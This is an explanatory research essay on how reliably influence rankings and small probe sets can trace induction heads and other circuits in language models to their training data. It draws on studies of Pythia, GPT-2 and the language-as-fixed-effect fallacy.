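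A check on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, goes outside this family. The in-context-learning score measures how much better a model predicts text when it has more context. Chen and colleagues describe it as the average loss on the first 50 tokens minus the loss at token 500, although their printed formula has the opposite sign. For example, if the early loss is 5 and the later loss is 4.2, the score is 0.8.

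Repeating the top examples raised this score and removing them lowered it, in step with the induction score. Wikipedia articles repeat names and phrases but, unlike the probes, do not consist of repeated random blocks, so the selected examples affected more than the model's handling of text resembling the probes.

The link between induction heads and the gain in in-context learning is less certain. Repetitive files could teach the model other ways to use earlier text, and these would also raise the in-context-learning score. Chen and colleagues call the result causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but accept that they cannot rule out hidden common causes. They changed the training data, which may have affected the heads and in-context learning separately. To isolate the heads' effect, they would also need to measure how much of the gain disappears when the heads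 are switched off.

### Why the heads formed with 95% of examples masked

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the training examples in the window, and the induction score still rose. This result seems hard to reconcile with the removal tests, where masking just under 10% of the examples delayed the head's formation.

The difference is in which examples remain. Each training step normally uses 1,024 examples, so masking 95% at random leaves about 51, with the same mixture of repetitive and ordinary text as the full set. Their mean gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the full set's, but is about 4.5 times as noisy. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, also rescales updates according to recent gradient sizes, so a weaker average gradient doesn't necessarily make the steps much smaller. Masking the top 10%, by contrast, removes the examples that contribute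 most to the head.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the head forms through steady accumulation. In a simple version of this idea, the head appears once the total influence reaches some threshold. If the top 10% of examples supply half of that influence, removing them halves the rate of accumulation and doubles the time the head takes to form. Repeating them instead raises the rate by half and cuts the time by a third. Real training is less regular, but the head forms in both cases, which matches the observation that most of the altered models eventually reached similar scores.

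The experiments therefore identify data that controls how fast induction heads form, but not a small group of examples without which the heads would never form. Chen and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the top examples as "necessary for circuit development". They are more accurate in their plain-language summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, where they claim control over the heads' "emergence rate".

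Copying reduces the loss on many kinds of text, including prose that repeats a person's name, so almost any large sample contains some training signal for an induction head. The high-ranking files supply more of this signal per example, but a researcher could remove all the XML and LaTeX and still find that the head forms. Calling the high-ranking files the "origin" of the head therefore shouldn't imply that it needs them to form.

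### Influence also depends on the stage of training

Chen and colleagues found that high-influence examples were spread evenly over the window, even though the induction score rose sharply within it. They also replaced the top examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top examples from earlier or later steps. All the replacements worked better than random ones.

The published algorithm scores all examples with one set of model parameters, and Pythia's training data is shuffled. Each part of the window should therefore contain about the same number of high-scoring examples, whether or not an example's effect depends on when the model sees it. To find out whether influence changes over time, a researcher has to score the same examples at different checkpoints.

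Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, did this with a different estimate of influence. They take a checkpoint and sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters, favouring those with low loss. They then measure how the loss on a training example z varies together with the loss on a query q. With minus the query's loss as the observable, the score is

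**I(z,q) = Cov(loss on z, loss on q)**

When the score is positive, parameter changes that lower one loss tend to lower the other. The method doesn't require an inverse Hessian, so it works at checkpoints far from the end of training.

Lee and colleagues predict that influence will often peak when a model moves from one way of solving a problem to another. Suppose that a fraction π of the sampled parameters uses the new solution, which lowers the loss on z by a and on q by b. The switch then adds

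**π(1 − π)ab**

to the covariance. If a is 2 and b is 1, this term is 0.18 when a tenth of the samples use the new solution, 0.5 when half do, and zero when all do. If the new solution helps one text and harms the other, the term is negative, so the total influence can change sign.

The first test used a small network that learns the features of eight animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Removing an example for a short period had the largest effect when its estimated influence was highest.

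For Pythia, Lee and colleagues grouped tokens from natural text by role, such as opening brackets, word endings, or tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the context, and averaged the influence between groups. Influence among the repeated-pattern tokens began to change direction at about training step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000, and then declined. They connect this with a similar rise and fall that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found in the induction circuit of Pythia models.

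These queries are repeated patterns in ordinary text, so the result does not depend on random blocks. The result offers some independent support for the idea that repetition in the training data is linked to the model's ability to use repetition. But it covers broad groups of tokens, uses the whole model's loss and does not rank individual examples, so it cannot confirm that Chen and colleagues found the right files.

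Chen and colleagues stop scoring data for the 14-million-parameter model at about step 2,000, when the head has largely formed, but Lee and colleagues found that influence among repeated tokens keeps growing long after that. The same probe set might therefore rank different training data highest at step 30,000, but neither study compares full rankings from one probe set at several checkpoints.

Part of such a change would come from the probe's own gradient. For the previous-token probe, the gradient includes the factor A(1 − A), where A is the share of the head's attention on the correct position. This factor is about 0.01 when A is 1% or 99%, and 0.25 when A is 50%. Positions with intermediate attention therefore dominate the gradient, and the set of such positions changes between checkpoints as the head develops.

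Lee and colleagues warn that methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's scores from several checkpoints, can hide its role at particular stages of training because positive and negative scores cancel. The total may still be a fair estimate of the example's overall effect.

Lee and colleagues also tested timing directly by giving repeated patterns extra weight at different points in training. This sped up the development of induction heads much more when the circuit was beginning to form than earlier. That may help explain why spreading the extra natural examples over steps 900 to 1,400 worked better for Chen and colleagues than adding them all at step 900. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to smoother training, but spreading the examples out also meant more of them arrived while the head was forming.

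## What can a small probe set establish about a mechanism or circuit?

Influence rankings are often used to explain where a part of a model came from, as in the induction-head experiments. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. These training examples influence the model on these probes.
2. The probes represent the behaviour.
3. The behaviour runs through this circuit.
4. Therefore, these examples helped form the circuit.

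Any of the first three statements can be false, and the conclusion can be false even when all three are true.

Influence scores are estimates, so a training example can rank highly on the probes without affecting the model's behavior on them. For example, the comics podcast that ranked first for Chang and colleagues' Cadillac query probably had nothing to do with the answer. A retraining test on the same probes can detect such errors if the group of examples being tested is large enough for its effect to stand out from the variation between training runs.

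### Probes from one kind of text

The probes may also cover only part of what a component does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most activated each of several neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have seen a clear function and written probes for it.

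Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list came from a neuron, from a random direction in the model's activations, or from a random draw of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists, 82% of the random-direction lists and 14% of the randomly drawn lists. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

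The result for random directions matters most here because a random direction has no particular meaning to discover. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore similar to each other. Influence rankings also pick out the examples furthest along a direction, but in gradient space, so a coherent list of top training examples may be equally weak evidence of what a component learned.

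### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have long faced the same problem when choosing words for experiments. Suppose 50 people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and read the nouns faster. A standard test treats the people as a random sample, so it can show that other people would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because these ten nouns may happen to be short or familiar.

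In 1973, Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The researcher treats the words in a study as fixed, as if no others were of interest, but then draws a conclusion about all words. Clark argued that words have peculiarities just as people do, and proposed statistics that treat both as samples. The Psychonomic Society's *Putting p’s into lmer* says psychologists have been slow to accept this point and often still average over their stimuli without allowing for the variation between them.

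In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments to measure how often different tests report an effect that does not exist. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample did so at least ten times as often as intended, which would turn a 5% false-positive rate into 50% or more.

In attribution, the probes correspond to the words and the training examples to the people. Suppose a researcher tests whether repetitive training documents score higher than ordinary prose on three probes. With a million documents, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant. That result extends to other documents from the same corpus, but not to other probes.

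Careful matching, as in minimal pairs, reduces the problem with small probe sets by removing irrelevant differences between items. But the effect may still vary between pairs, and measuring that variation requires more pairs.

### Why 100 probes can count as ten

Probes written from one template are not independent. Suppose a researcher writes T templates, fills in each one n times, and averages over all m = Tn probes. Across probes, the difference between two training examples' scores has variance s², and a share ρ of this variance comes from the template.

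1. The template effects contribute ρs²/T to the variance of the average, because there are only T of them.
2. The remaining variation contributes (1 − ρ)s²/m, because it is different for every probe.
3. Since T = m/n, the two add up to s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/m.

With independent probes the variance would be s²/m, so the effective sample size, which is the number of independent probes that would give the same precision, is

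**m / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

For 100 probes from 5 templates, with n = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/10.5, or about 9.5. In the earlier example with a true gap of 0.2 and s = 1, these probes would put the two training examples in the wrong order about 27% of the time, compared with 2% for 100 independent probes.

Adding more fillings of the same templates barely helps. With 1,000 fillings per template, the set has 5,000 probes but is still worth slightly less than ten independent ones. Adding templates helps much more. 100 probes spread over 20 templates are worth about 33 independent probes, and 100 probes that each use a different template are worth 100.

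All of this treats the templates as a random sample from a population that the researcher has to define. Even if all five templates show an effect, up to 45% of that population could still fail to show it at the 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five templates are also too few to estimate ρ well.

### How circuits change with the prompts

There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for influence rankings. Research on circuits offers indirect evidence, because it has tested whether the choice of prompts changes which components researchers credit with the same behaviour.

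Much of this research uses the indirect object identification task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. They tested it by replacing activations outside the circuit with averages from similar prompts that named three different people. On prompts from 15 templates, the model kept 87% of its preference, measured in logits, for the correct name over the repeated one. This percentage is called the circuit's faithfulness.

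Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this figure depends heavily on the details of the test. It rose when they replaced the activations on individual connections instead of those of whole components. It was also consistently higher for prompts that name John first, as in the example, than for prompts that begin "When Mary and John".

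The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%.

Miller and colleagues found values in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, and concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) offers a more reassuring explanation. In its experiments, extreme values usually came from prompts where the full model's preference barely changed between the original and the altered prompt, so the formula divided by almost zero. The actual gap between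 the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

Prompts alone do not define a circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. This connection counts as part of the circuit when its signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not when the signal is replaced with one from another input, which has the same positions. An attribution study that traces "the circuit" for some prompts therefore also depends on how the circuit was tested.

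Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the data. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

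| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

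Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. This may be partly because each resample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others. The rows also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Some of the circuits were also poor explanations of the model. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, the indirect-object circuits in one comparison had only 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts.

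Better methods could reduce some of this instability, but probably not all of it. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for individual prompts, instead of using the usual approximations. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean.

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the variation between circuits to templates. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also differed by template for two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. In one test, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that should have made plural verbs more likely and applied it to a different prompt, where it made singular verbs more likely.

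Méloux and colleagues found fairly stable results under paraphrasing, which seems to conflict with the idea that circuits depend on the prompt template. But they averaged over whole datasets, and two datasets with a similar mix of templates can give similar averages even if the circuits behind individual prompts differ. If influence rankings also depend on templates, ρ could be high, and a probe set with five templates could miss an important group.

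### Several circuits for one behaviour

A behaviour may run through more than one circuit, even for a fixed set of prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

Two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the connections in either. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one subgraph, but only 11 appeared in every subgraph. We might therefore learn little about one subgraph from a ranking of training data based on another that does the same task.

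The low overlap may exaggerate how much the subgraphs differ, though. Those 11 shared connections were over 90% accurate on their own, and just three connections were 86.7% accurate. Removing any two of those three from the otherwise intact model reduced its accuracy from 100% to about 31%, although removing any one made almost no difference. Most of the connections in the larger subgraphs may contribute little, so two subgraphs could share the essential connections and differ in the others.

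Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. When they searched for subgraphs without them, average accuracy on the full task was only 52.3%, close to guessing. But when they searched separately for each order of names in the prompts, they found sparse subgraphs that worked without them.

But the narrower prompts may have made the task easier. If the repeated name always comes first, the answer is always the second name, so a subgraph can pick it by position without detecting which name is repeated. This shortcut fails when the prompts mix the two orders. The three connections may therefore be dispensable only for the easier task.

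A circuit may also serve many behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. With one common discovery method, any two circuits in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. The comparison counted whole components, which makes high overlap more likely than counting connections does. Still, training data that affects a shared component could matter for several behaviours, including ones the probes do not measure.

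Different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studies a copying task close to the one that defines induction heads, in which a model that has seen A B C D should predict D when A B C appears again. The paper extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its prompts use tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a control set sampled by frequency.

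The circuits had different connections in each band, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. However, connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved copying in the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models where direct tests had confirmed that these two rules used different components, the method detected a functional difference between the circuits. The test on Pythia could still have missed differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

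These results suggest that models copy rare and common tokens in the same way. The random tokens in the induction probes could be mostly rare or mostly common, depending on how a researcher samples them, and the two kinds of probe might still rank the training data differently.

### From influence to formation

Even if the probes represent a behaviour that runs through one known circuit, the training examples that influence the model's answers to them may have had no part in forming that circuit. For example, a document that mentions Mary many times could make "Mary" a more likely answer to any prompt without changing how the model identifies indirect objects.

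Influence can also change sign during training, as it did between "dog" and "sparrow" in Lee and colleagues' network. A score computed from the finished model could therefore have the wrong sign for the stage when the circuit formed.

Chen and colleagues restricted the gradients to one head, which excludes effects that bypass that head but also effects that reach it through an earlier head. They considered summing influence along the whole path, but decided this would mix an example's direct effect on the earlier head with the effect that passes through the later one.

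### Five claims and the evidence they need

How large a probe set needs to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. The table ranks five claims about a group of training examples, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The examples influence the model on these inputs | Removing or repeating them changes the observable on the probes more than removing or repeating random examples does |
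| They influence the behaviour | The change also appears with new templates and sources, and the uncertainty estimate treats templates as the sample |
| They influence a component | The component's function changes on inputs other than the probes, while unrelated components change less |
| They influenced the circuit's formation | Retraining through the period when the circuit forms changes its timing or strength in several runs with different initial parameters, and switching the circuit off disrupts the behaviour |
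| They are the circuit's sole origin | The circuit never forms without them, however long training continues, and no other data can replace them |

Without a retraining test, an influence ranking does not fully establish even the weakest claim. The stronger claims also do not always imply the weaker ones, because data can have a large effect on one component but little effect on the behaviour if other components compensate. This may have happened in the largest model of the induction-head experiments.

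The claim that a group of training examples is the only origin of a mechanism is the hardest to support, because it concerns all the data outside the group. For induction heads, the evidence is against this claim, since they still formed when a random 95% of examples were masked.

### When a few probes are enough

Sampling is much less of a problem when a rule defines the function exactly. An induction head's copying rule applies to any sequence of tokens, so a program can generate as many independent probes as a researcher needs. These probes look nothing like ordinary text, but that matters little if the training examples selected with them change copying on a different kind of text.

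Chen and colleagues' experiments nearly meet this standard. Repeating the top examples improved the models' use of context in Wikipedia articles as well. Data augmentation based on their method left general language-modelling loss and factual recall almost unchanged in three Pythia models, so the extra data did not simply make the models better at everything.

An exact rule is not enough to establish a mechanism if the probes allow a shortcut. For example, induction probes allow one when the block length is fixed, and indirect-object prompts allow one when the names always appear in the same order. Researchers can remove such shortcuts by varying the length or the order, but they have to think of the shortcuts first.

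A small probe set is also enough only if the model uses the same computation wherever the rule applies. The rule for indirect object identification is simple (list the names, drop the repeated one and output the other), but Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that copying uses one computation across common and rare tokens, so a small set of random-token probes is easier to defend there.

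Many behaviours of interest, such as refusal, sycophancy and misalignment, follow no fixed rule. They depend on context and on someone's judgement of the answer, so twenty more prompts from the same template add little. Studies of these behaviours need probes from several independent sources, and a retraining test on prompts from a source that wasn't used to rank the training data.

A successful retraining test shows only that the selected examples have an effect. Many training files contain repeated text, so two sets of induction probes could select mostly different files that speed up the induction head's formation equally well. Retraining would confirm both selections, even if their top-k overlap were close to zero.
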